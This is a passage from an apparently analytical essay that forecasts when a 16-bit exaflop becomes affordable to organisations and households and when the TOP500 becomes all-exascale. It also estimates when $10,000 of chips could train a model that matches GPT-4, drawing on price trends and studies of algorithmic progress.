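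| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 288 | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 19.2 | 5.7 times |

In 16-bit arithmetic, memory bandwidth has grown faster than computing speed. An H100 has to do about 300 operations per byte fetched to stay busy, and a Rubin about 210. In 8-bit arithmetic, the requirement has risen from 590 operations to 910. Memory capacity has stopped growing for now, since Rubin has no more memory than the GB300.

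Memory bandwidth is difficult to raise. Chu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that Nvidia was aiming for 22 terabytes per second but that memory suppliers were struggling. They expected the first chips to reach about 20. Nvidia now lists 19.2 terabytes per second.

Still, chip designers are focusing more on memory. Epoch AI's index of how fast chips can run AI models accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for its 8-bit computing power.

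### Optical, reversible and other designs

Ho and colleagues' limit applies to conventional chips. They exclude computers that calculate with light, combine memory with logic or recover the energy used in each switching operation, and any of these could in principle do better.

Light is already useful for moving data. One version of Nvidia's Spectrum-6 network switch has 32 optical engines in the same package as the switching chip. These engines turn electrical signals into light for the fibres between racks. Chu and colleagues expect the version without built-in optics to be more common. Either way, the processors at both ends still do their arithmetic with transistors.

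Calculating with light is less advanced. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the American company Lightmatter described a photonic processor that ran standard neural networks almost as accurately as electronic chips. The processor used about 80 watts to do 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format whose numbers share scale factors. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, a little over half the H100's efficiency. Multiplying numbers with light takes very little energy, but converting data between electrical and optical form takes a lot.

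Putting memory beside the arithmetic circuits has produced better results. IBM's NorthPole, a research chip from 2023, keeps an entire neural network in its internal memory. IBM reported that the chip classified 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia GPU made with a similar generation of transistors. But that GPU was six years old, NorthPole works with numbers of 8 bits or fewer, and a model too large for its 224 megabytes has to be split across several chips.

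Reversible computing has the most potential. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information, so a circuit that can run each step backwards has no fixed minimum energy use. Such a circuit charges its wires gradually, then returns most of the energy to the power supply for reuse instead of losing it as heat. In 2025, the British start-up Vaire Computing tested a prototype that recovered part of the energy in some simple circuits, but it is still very far from a processor that could compete with a GPU. The savings also depend on switching slowly, so a reversible exaflop computer would need many more transistors than a conventional one, and a household would have to afford them.

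## Projecting when an exaflop becomes ordinary

If present trends continue, an organisation will be able to buy a 16-bit exaflop for $1 million in about 2036, and a household will be able to buy one for $10,000 in about 2050. The TOP500 is unlikely to consist entirely of exascale machines before about 2070. Customers who book ahead can already rent an exaflop.

All of the projected dates come from one formula:

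years = ln(required improvement) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth)

The required improvement is how many times cheaper or faster the computer has to become. If a machine costs $8 million, the target is $1 million, and price-performance grows 41% a year, doubling every two years, then the required eightfold improvement takes three doublings, or six years. Calculating ln 8 ÷ ln 1.41 gives the same answer.

The growth rate matters much more than the starting price. At 40% annual growth, doubling the starting price delays any target by only two years. Slowing growth from 40% to 30% delays the household date by almost seven years.

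### From the price of chips to a date

Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 puts the chips for a 16-bit exaflop at $11.4 million. Getting that down to $1 million takes an 11.4-fold improvement. At Epoch's growth rate of 49% a year,

ln 11.4 ÷ ln 1.49 = 2.43 ÷ 0.399 = 6.1 years,

which is early 2032. The $10,000 target takes a 1,140-fold improvement, or 17.7 years, which is 2043. Epoch's 90% interval for the growth rate, 36% to 66%, moves the $10,000 date to 2048 or 2039.

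These dates are too early because Epoch's average is lower than what most buyers pay for a working 16-bit cluster. A better projection would start from $33 million, the cost of a working cluster of Nvidia chips, and use growth of 40% a year, the best estimate for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Starting point | Cost of a 16-bit exaflop | Growth per year | Reaches $1 million | Reaches $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
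| Epoch's average, chips only | $11.4 million | 66% | 2030 | 2039 |
| Epoch's average, chips only | $11.4 million | 49% | 2032 | 2043 |
| Epoch's average, chips only | $11.4 million | 36% | 2033 | 2048 |
| Nvidia chips only | $16 million | 40% | 2034 | 2047 |
| Working cluster of Nvidia chips | $33 million | 40% | 2036 | 2050 |

The targets are in 2025 dollars because the trend is adjusted for inflation. If consumer prices rise 2.5% a year, the household's $10,000 will be about $18,000 in 2050 dollars.

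The organisation's date is fairly firm. The cheapest cluster estimate, $23 million, with 49% growth gives 2033, and the most expensive with 36% growth gives 2037. The household's date requires the trend to continue for more than twice as long, so small differences in the growth rate affect it more.

### Starting from what a household pays

Households buy graphics cards rather than data-centre chips, so projecting from graphics card prices is a useful check. An exaflop takes about 4,800 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards. At the November 2026 price of $6,599 each, they cost $31 million, nearly the same as a working cluster.

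| Price of an RTX 5090 | Cards for an exaflop | $10,000 at 40% a year | $10,000 at 33% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,999 (January 2025, launch) | $9.5 million | 2045 | 2049 |
| $4,999 (September 2026) | $24 million | 2049 | 2053 |
| $6,599 (November 2026) | $31 million | 2050 | 2055 |

The 33% column uses the long-run rate for graphics cards of all kinds. That rate is based on 32-bit speeds, so it is conservative for 16-bit work.

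The top row assumes prices return to the old trend as though the memory shortage had never occurred, and the bottom row assumes the whole increase is permanent. A delay of two to four years is most likely, which would put the date between 2047 and 2049 at 40% growth. The rest of the computer adds to the price of the cards, so 2050 is a reasonable central estimate.

Power consumption is an obstacle as well as price. If energy efficiency follows its older trends, an exaflop computer could run from a 1.5-kilowatt socket sometime between 2044 and 2051, but efficiency may hit a physical limit first.

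### Renting comes first

Renting an exaflop of H100s for an hour costs $3,000 to $4,000, which many organisations and some individuals could afford today. Finding a thousand linked chips available on demand is harder.

Renting an exaflop should get easier as the number of chips needed falls. If an exaflop fit in one rack, a provider could rent it out much as it now rents out a single server. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack provides 0.29 exaflops at dense 16-bit precision. Speed per chip grew about 42% a year between the H100 and Rubin. At that rate, a 72-chip rack would reach one exaflop in about 2030, and racks with more chips would get there sooner. If the chip shortage continues, however, providers could still have no exaflop to rent by the hour because they have sold all their capacity on long contracts.

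### A 64-bit exaflop at home

A household that wanted to run scientific simulations would have to wait longer. Frontier and El Capitan each had an announced cost of $600 million, so comparing their speeds gives a rough price trend for 64-bit arithmetic. El Capitan is 34% faster and arrived two and a half years later, so measured 64-bit speed per dollar rose about 12% a year, before adjusting for inflation. Two machines with rounded prices are weak evidence, but Nvidia's newer chips cost more per 64-bit operation than the H100, so they give no reason to expect faster progress.

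| Starting point | Growth per year | Reaches $1 million | Reaches $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, $330 million per measured exaflop | 12% | 2076 | 2116 |
| El Capitan, $330 million per measured exaflop | 40% | 2042 | 2055 |
| GB200 chips imitating 64-bit arithmetic, $270 million | 40% | 2042 | 2056 |

The second row is a best case in which manufacturers start improving 64-bit chips as quickly as AI chips. The third row doesn't assume this, because imitation gets cheaper whenever 8-bit chips do. An imitation exaflop should therefore arrive about eight years after a 16-bit one. Because of the energy limit, the dates in this table matter mainly to laboratories.

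### How teraflop and petaflop machines spread

Supercomputers have passed two similar milestones since the TOP500 began. Intel's ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, was the first teraflop machine. It entered the list in June 1997 at 1.068 teraflops, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. IBM's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, became the first petaflop machine in June 2008.

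By June 2005, every machine on the TOP500 list exceeded a teraflop, and the slowest ran at 1.166 teraflops (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2005). In June 2019, the whole list exceeded a petaflop for the first time, with the slowest machine at 1.022 petaflops (TOP500, 2019). The whole list reached a teraflop eight years after the first machine did, and a petaflop eleven years after the first machine did.

Teraflop and petaflop machines both spread slowly at first and then very quickly. The number of teraflop machines was 12 in June 2001, 47 in November 2002, 131 in November 2003 and 500 in June 2005. The number of petaflop machines rose from 272 to 429 in the six months to November 2018, according to the news site CDRinfo, and reached 500 seven months later. Growth accelerates because many machines near the bottom of the list have similar speeds, so they pass a threshold at about the same time.

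Exascale machines are spreading more slowly than petaflop machines did. TOP500 (2012) counted 23 petaflop machines four and a half years after Roadrunner. In November 2026, four and a half years after Frontier, there were five exascale machines.

| | Teraflop | Petaflop | Exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine on the list | June 1997 | June 2008 | June 2022 |
| Machines 4.5 years later | 12 to 47 | 23 | 5 |
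| Speed of the 500th machine at that time | 94.3 gigaflops | 76.5 teraflops | 2.857 petaflops |
| Improvement the 500th machine still needed | 11-fold | 13-fold | 350-fold |
| Every machine past the mark | June 2005 | June 2019 | not yet |

Secrecy doesn't explain the difference. Adding all three unranked Chinese machines would raise the exascale count only to eight, and the 2012 count was also incomplete. Blue Waters, a supercomputer in Illinois, could run real applications at a petaflop, but its owners chose not to submit a score.

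Frontier was not unusually far ahead of its time either. When it entered the TOP500 list, it was 2.5 times as fast as the second machine. Roadrunner was 2.1 times as fast as its nearest rival, according to figures in *The TOP500 Project* (Meuer, 2008).

The last two rows matter most for a forecast. When petaflop machines were as old as exascale machines are now, the slowest computer on the list needed to become 13 times faster to reach a petaflop, while today's slowest needs to become 350 times faster to reach an exaflop.

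### When the 500th machine could reach an exaflop

The speed of the 500th machine was 94.3 gigaflops in November 2001 (TOP500, 2001) and grew more than 800-fold in the next eleven years. Growth has since slowed. The speed rose 30% in the six months to November 2011 (TOP500 *Highlights*, 2011), 15% in the six months to November 2014 (TOP500 *Highlights*, 2014), and less than 4% in the six months to June 2026.

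It rose 7.3% in the six months after that, as 翁 reports, equivalent to about 15% a year. At 15% a year,

ln 350 ÷ ln 1.15 = 5.86 ÷ 0.140 = 42 years,

which puts an all-exascale list near 2069. Other periods give very different answers.

| Period | Growth of the 500th machine per year | Every machine exascale |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 to November 2012 | 84% | 2036 |
| November 2012 to November 2019 | 47% | 2042 |
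| November 2019 to November 2026 | 14% | 2071 |
| November 2025 to November 2026 | 11% | 2082 |

The pre-2013 rate is no longer realistic. Chips have been harder to improve since Dennard scaling broke down, and new systems now displace far fewer old ones. The last-place system in June 2005 would have ranked 299th six months earlier, so new systems had pushed it down about 200 places. The last-place system in June 2026 had ranked 476th, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), so it fell only 24 places.

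China's withdrawal also holds down the entry level, because slower computers elsewhere have kept places that newer Chinese ones would otherwise have taken. China had 228 machines on the list in November 2019 and 18 in November 2026. If it resumed full submissions, the entry level would probably jump once rather than return to its old growth rate.

The upper part of the list has kept improving much faster. The 100th-ranked machine ran at 1.97 petaflops in November 2018 and 22.74 in November 2026, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET for the later figure. That is growth of 36% a year, and at that rate there would be 100 exascale machines by 2039. This date is probably too early, because the performance of the 100th machine rose only 4% in the latest six months and the machines on order suggest a total of about seven exascale machines in the early 2030s.

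Still, requiring every machine on the list to reach an exaflop is a very demanding standard. TOP500 already considered teraflop machines "in widespread use" in November 2002, when the list had 47 of them. By that looser standard, exascale supercomputers could be commonplace around 2040, three decades before the 500th machine reaches an exaflop.

A projection to 2069 also assumes that the TOP500, which is only 33 years old, will last another 42 years, and that people will still care about HPL then. The date is best read as meaning that, on the present trend, the list won't become all-exascale within any useful planning period.

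The US government retired ASCI Red, the first teraflop machine, in June 2006, when it was still one of the 500 fastest computers, according to *World's first teraflop supercomputer decommissioned* (2006). By then, all 500 had reached a teraflop. By contrast, Frontier will almost certainly be retired decades before all 500 reach an exaflop.

### From the supercomputer to the desktop

Another way to forecast is to measure how long home computers took to match earlier record holders. The answer depends on the number format.

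| Milestone | First supercomputer, 64-bit | First single graphics chip for home computers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teraflop | ASCI Red, 1997 | AMD Radeon HD 4850, 2008, in 32-bit | 11 years |
| Teraflop | ASCI Red, 1997 | AMD Radeon HD 7970 GHz Edition, 2012, in 64-bit | 15 years |
| Petaflop | Roadrunner, 2008 | Nvidia RTX 5090, 2025, in 4-bit | 17 years |
| Petaflop | Roadrunner, 2008 | none yet in 16-bit or 64-bit | over 18 years |

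(The supercomputers' speeds are HPL scores, and the graphics chips' are dense peaks.)

Counting 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic puts the first home teraflop four years earlier. For the petaflop, the format makes a much bigger difference. The RTX 5090 does about 1.7 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic but only 0.21 in 16-bit. In 64-bit arithmetic it reaches 1.6 teraflops, not much more than the Radeon of 2012. Manufacturers stopped giving gaming chips fast 64-bit circuits because games don't need them, so home computers may never reach a petaflop in 64-bit arithmetic.

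It is too optimistic to expect an exaflop on the desktop between 2033 and 2039, which is 11 to 17 years after Frontier's debut. One reason is that record machines have grown larger as well as more efficient. Roadrunner used 2.35 megawatts and Frontier uses 24.6, about ten times as much. Home computers can't grow like this because a wall socket supplies no more power than it did in 2008. With improvement of 40% a year, making up a tenfold difference in power takes about seven years.

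The price trend gives a longer lag. At November 2026 prices, $10,000 buys about 0.32 petaflops of 16-bit speed in RTX 5090s. If that grew by 40% a year, it would reach a petaflop in 2030, 22 years after Roadrunner, and an exaflop in 2050, 28 years after Frontier.

Even that comparison understates the lag, because it uses 16-bit speed for home computers and 64-bit speed for Frontier. Summit had already passed an exaflop in 16-bit arithmetic by 2019, so the lag is over 30 years when measured in 16-bit arithmetic for both.

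A household willing to use lower-precision arithmetic could buy an exaflop sooner. The RTX 5090 is eight times faster in 4-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, a one-time gain equal to about six years of 40% annual growth. A 4-bit exaflop would therefore cost $10,000 in about 2044.

Supercomputers can save time in the same way. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's B200 chips, scores 0.135 exaflops on HPL but 3.3 exaflops, or 24 times as much, on the mixed-precision test, HPL-MxP. At the 15% annual growth of the 500th-ranked machine, a 24-fold improvement would take 23 years. By mixed-precision scores, at least ten machines are already exascale, because the top ten on that test all exceed an exaflop.

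### The projected dates

| Meaning of "commonplace" | Central date | Plausible range | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can rent a 16-bit exaflop by the hour | 2030 | now to the mid-2030s | spare capacity at cloud providers |
| An organisation can buy one for $1 million | 2036 | 2033 to 2037 | whether the price covers servers and networks |
| A household can own one for $10,000 | 2050 | 2045 to 2055, or never | growth of price-performance, and the energy limit |
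| Every TOP500 machine has an FP64 exaflop | about 2070 | 2042 to 2082 | growth in the speed of the 500th machine |

The ranges reflect different starting prices and past growth rates. They don't account for a war that stops chip production, a new kind of computer or a collapse in demand for AI. The upper end of the household range is also uncertain, because any permanent slowdown in chip improvement would push the date well past 2055.

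### Common errors

Mixing number formats can easily produce a date that is much too early. Nvidia's GB200 rack has 1.44 exaflops in sparse 4-bit arithmetic, and its 72 chips cost about $2.7 million, or $1.9 million per exaflop. If performance per dollar grows 40% a year, that price falls to $10,000 per exaflop in 2041. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips cost about $15 million per exaflop, and the price reaches $10,000 in 2047. Only the later date applies to the 16-bit exaflop used here. Applying an AI price trend to El Capitan's 64-bit cost also mixes formats.

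Launch prices distort projections when buyers can't get them. Starting from the RTX 5090's $1,999 launch price instead of its November 2026 price makes the household date five years earlier. About three and a half of those years come from the price increase, and the rest come from starting the projection in January 2025.

Growth is also uneven, so a projection depends heavily on which period it extends. Starting from the same $11.4 million, a $10,000 exaflop would arrive in 2146 at the rate of the slow phase in Epoch AI's data (6% a year), but in 2036 at the rate of the fast phase (a doubling every year). A trend should cover at least two generations of chips, including the slow period between them.

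Averages can mislead in the list projection, because a few very fast new machines can raise the average while the slowest machine barely changes. The combined speed of the 500 machines was 1.65 exaflops in November 2019, according to TOP500's *November 2019* (2019), and has since grown 42% a year to 19.6 exaflops. At that rate, the average machine would reach an exaflop in 2036, but the five exascale machines supply more than a third of the total.

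## Estimating when a home computer could train a frontier model

A household that owned an exaflop computer could train a capable AI model, but not one that matched the best of its day. Frontier training runs, the largest of their time, are growing much faster than chips are getting cheaper. Matching a particular old model is easier. Sometime in the 2030s, a $10,000 computer could probably train a model that scores as well as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

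### What an exaflop can train

At 40% utilisation, a 16-bit exaflop does about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day, or 3.5 × 10^24 in 100 days.

The usual estimate of the work in a training run is

FLOP = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the computer works out how to correct it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An exaflop machine could do that in 95 days. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, six times what the machine does in 100 days.

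The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The biggest sites could now go well beyond that. Colossus 2, for example, could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if it ran as a single cluster.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on one exaflop | Time on $10,000 of chips |
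|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's ability, with 2026 methods | 4 × 10^19 | 100 seconds | 1.3 days |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 9 days | 28 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 95 days | 300 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 years | 1,900 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 40 years | 45,000 years |

(At 40% utilisation. The last column uses Epoch's average chip price for the end of 2025, which buys 0.88 petaflops for $10,000.)

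### Why the frontier moves out of reach

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A dollar buys only 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, so a household with a fixed budget falls behind by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4, every year. Companies have kept up mainly by spending more, and Epoch estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year.

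Companies' spending can't grow that fast for long, but the household wouldn't catch up even if that spending stopped growing. Companies' training runs would still grow as chips improved, at the same rate as the household's. At Epoch's average price, the chips in Colossus 2 would cost about $17 billion, 1.7 million times the household's $10,000 budget, and cheaper chips wouldn't change that ratio. Better algorithms wouldn't narrow the gap either if companies could use them too.

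The household could eventually match today's largest data centre, though it would take

ln 1,700,000 ÷ ln 1.49 = 36 years,

or until about 2061. At 40% growth, the better estimate for 16-bit arithmetic, it would take until about 2068.

Growth at the frontier has not been perfectly steady. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were seeing poor returns from larger runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also describes the disappointment that met OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025. A pause of a year or two would do very little to help a household catch up, because the gap is at least a factor of tens of thousands.

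### GPT-4 on $10,000 of chips

An old model is a target that stays still. Doing GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes 6.1 exaflops, or about $69 million of chips at Epoch's average price. To bring that down to $10,000, chips have to become 6,900 times cheaper:

ln 6,900 ÷ ln 1.49 = 22 years,

which gives 2048.

That date assumes that the household repeats the original run with the methods of 2022. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, and a common estimate of this algorithmic efficiency is that the FLOP required fall threefold a year. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so by the end of 2025 the requirement would already have fallen 38-fold. That leaves a factor of about 185, and the cost would be falling 1.49 × 3 = 4.5 times a year:

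ln 185 ÷ ln 4.5 = 3.5 years,

which gives 2029. The assumption about algorithms therefore moves the date by 19 years, much more than any reasonable disagreement about the price of chips.

### Where the threefold rate comes from

The rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well each model predicted the next word in two standard collections of text. The researchers then fitted a formula in which a model's error falls as its size and its training data grow:

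error = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other constants are fitted to the data. To measure progress, they replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a model from 2023 behaves like a larger model from 2015 trained on more text. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95% interval was roughly 5 to 14 months, or 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year.

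Anson Ho has since become less sure of the result. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he points out that the formula assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at a given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. Yet most later estimates are higher than threefold a year. Ho's best guess, which includes the training that follows pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

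Some of the higher estimates depend on very few models. One method picks a level of ability and tracks the least compute that any model used to reach it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025 and separates methods shared across the field from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, by a factor of 7.5 in under two years, or roughly threefold a year. By early 2025, the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a low fixed score needed one-fiftieth as much compute as its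 counterpart in January 2023, a drop of about sixfold a year.

Mertens and colleagues also find that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Better methods matter most for reaching old levels of ability with small models, which is what a household would be trying to do. But some of those small models were trained using larger ones, and a household training from scratch wouldn't have that help.

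### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most serious challenge to the threefold rate. If the compute needed to reach a given error fell 2.8-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, it fell about 22,000-fold in total. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the sources of that fall by training small language models, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more compute each model needed to reach the same error.

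Most improvements individually saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, they made small models 7.9 times more efficient. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and models that activate only some of their weights raises the total gain to about 76 times. That leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

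Gundlach and colleagues think it comes from improvements that help large models more than small ones. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. At a modest level of performance the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and at a better level 29 times less. If that trend holds up to the larger runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, the gains multiply as follows:

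352 (transformers) × 3.7 (a better balance between model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) = about 3,400.

That is 2.1-fold a year, and two changes account for nearly all of it.

GPT-4 was already a transformer, so the largest efficiency gain came before it and can't reduce the computation a home computer would need to match it. Matching it at home would also mean using smaller training runs, where such improvements help less. In the paper's example, the efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern models grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

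The largest experiment used less than 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 2023 depends on extrapolating by four orders of magnitude or more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the same finding. Developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were working with ever more compute. People with small budgets might look for different methods and find them.

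The NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level as fast as possible on eight H100s, gives some evidence of what such people can achieve. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years. Much of this 31-fold gain came from applying methods that already existed. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software multiplied the speed by 6.7, adapted ideas by 3.0 and new inventions by 1.6. Two analyses that METR cites compare the latest records with the original GPT-2 of 2019, and both find that the FLOP needed fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

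Another experiment gives almost the same answer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. The combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year. Better text contributed a factor of 12 over the period, and better model design a factor of only 3.7. They warn that selecting text carefully may help small models more than large ones, because large models have the capacity to learn from nearly all of it.

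### The falling cost of GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, is the one former frontier model that people now retrain cheaply as a hobby. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has led two of these efforts, llm.c and its successor, nanochat. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) summarises the llm.c effort, and the figures for nanochat come from its project page.

| Date | Project | Hardware | Time | Cost |
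|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 2.02 hours | $48 |

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the January run represented a 600-fold reduction over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The last step, from three hours to two, came from changing the training text.

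The 2.5-fold annual rate already includes cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by the price trend would count hardware twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, roughly splits the seven-year improvement into factors of 6 for hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software that uses the chips more fully and 8 for better data. Without hardware, the improvement is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. Byrnes thinks learning algorithms have improved only about 30% a year since 2018, and that software tuning has a ceiling because no chip can exceed 100% utilisation.

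A home computer can already train a model comparable to GPT-2. The nanochat page puts the training run at 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one RTX 5090 could do in five and a half days at 40% utilisation. The page compares the resulting model to a kindergartener. But GPT-2 is a poor guide to when a home computer could train GPT-4, because training GPT-2 was never far beyond a household's budget. The original run cost about four times $10,000, while the chips to repeat GPT-4's cost about 7,000 times as much.

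### A more realistic date

The table below repeats the GPT-4 calculation with each rate. The last column uses 40% growth in price-performance and replaces Epoch's average chip with the RTX 5090, which a household can buy, at its November 2026 price.

| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Basis | Epoch's average chip | RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4's original methods | 2048 | 2056 |
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 2038 | 2041 |
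| 1.6-fold | small-scale experiments | 2034 | 2036 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess for all training | 2026 | 2026 |

The last row can't be right for a household training from scratch. It implies that anyone with $10,000 of chips could already train a GPT-4-level model in 100 days with about 10^21 FLOP. That is only 25 times the compute of the nanochat run, and nobody has shown that so little compute can produce a model close to GPT-4.

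OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, gives a better idea of what is possible. Epoch AI notes that its training compute was about the same as GPT-3's, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It scores 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 31% for the GPT-4 of June 2023. Matching GPT-4 on this test therefore took at least 68 times less compute after three years, a fourfold reduction each year. However, OpenAI had much larger models to help produce the training data, and gpt-oss-20b reasons at length before it answers, which GPT-4 didn't. Small models also tend to know fewer facts than large ones, so a small model that matches GPT-4 on a science test may not match it in general.

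If methods stopped improving with gpt-oss-20b and a household could copy its recipe, the training run would fit on $10,000 of average chips in 2037, or $10,000 of RTX 5090s in 2043. For the 2029 date to hold, a household would have to be able to match GPT-4 by then with about 10^22 FLOP, some 25 times less than gpt-oss-20b used.

The mid-2030s are therefore a more reasonable estimate than 2029 for training a model at home that matches GPT-4's test scores, with a range from about 2030 to the early 2040s. Power is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The 2037 version needs about 0.09 exaflops, which a 1.5-kilowatt socket could power if chips were 29 times as efficient as the GB200. Chips would reach that efficiency in about 2037 if 16-bit efficiency returned to growing 40% a year.

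### Memory, data and trial runs

Training needs memory as well as FLOP. A computer normally stores about 16 bytes for each weight during training: two for the weight, two for its latest correction and twelve for more precise copies and running averages used to update it. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, which would take 29 terabytes, the memory of 900 RTX 5090s. If memory per dollar keeps growing 9% a year, as it has on Nvidia's data-centre chips, $10,000 of graphics cards will not have that much memory until about 2100.

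A household would have to train a smaller model. Training one with 22 billion weights, the size of gpt-oss-20b, takes about 350 gigabytes of memory, or sixteen bytes per weight. The computer uses twelve of those bytes only once per training step, so it can keep them in ordinary memory, which is slower but cheaper. The graphics cards would need to hold the other 88 gigabytes, but at November 2026 prices $10,000 buys only 48. If the amount $10,000 buys grew by 9% a year, it would reach 88 gigabytes in seven years.

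Text is easier to obtain. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would fill about 60 terabytes uncompressed, which a gigabit connection could download in under six days. The public collections keep improving, but Patel and Han point out that most of them are selections from the same scrape of the web. Better selection can improve them only so much. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on material that outsiders can't get, including problems and answers written by human experts.

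Reinforcement learning is a larger obstacle to matching recent models. In this stage, a model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from training after pretraining. The method needs large collections of problems that a program can check. It also uses chips less efficiently, because the model writes each attempt one token at a time. But it can replace some pretraining. Early reasoning models improved as much on science and maths tests as they would have from about ten times more pretraining compute.

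Published figures for a training run usually leave out the failed attempts. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). A household that copies a published recipe can skip most of these experiments, but not all. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) found that settings he had tuned on small models didn't carry over to larger ones, so people have to test them at full size. If trial runs used three times as much computing as the final one, the 2048 date would slip by three and a half years and the 2029 date by one.

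Training with shorter numbers could make up for that. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic, and NVIDIA has since used 4-bit arithmetic to pretrain a large model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. If a household could use the RTX 5090's full 4-bit speed, it would gain the equivalent of six years of hardware progress.

### Running a model is much easier than training one

Headlines about frontier AI on a home computer are nearly always about running a model that a company has already trained. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a 1,000-token answer from a 32-billion-weight model takes about 6 × 10^13 FLOP. An RTX 5090 could do the arithmetic in under a second, although fetching the weights from memory takes longer. Training a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen2.5-32B, takes 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, over 50 billion times as much as writing the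 answer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a few to run.

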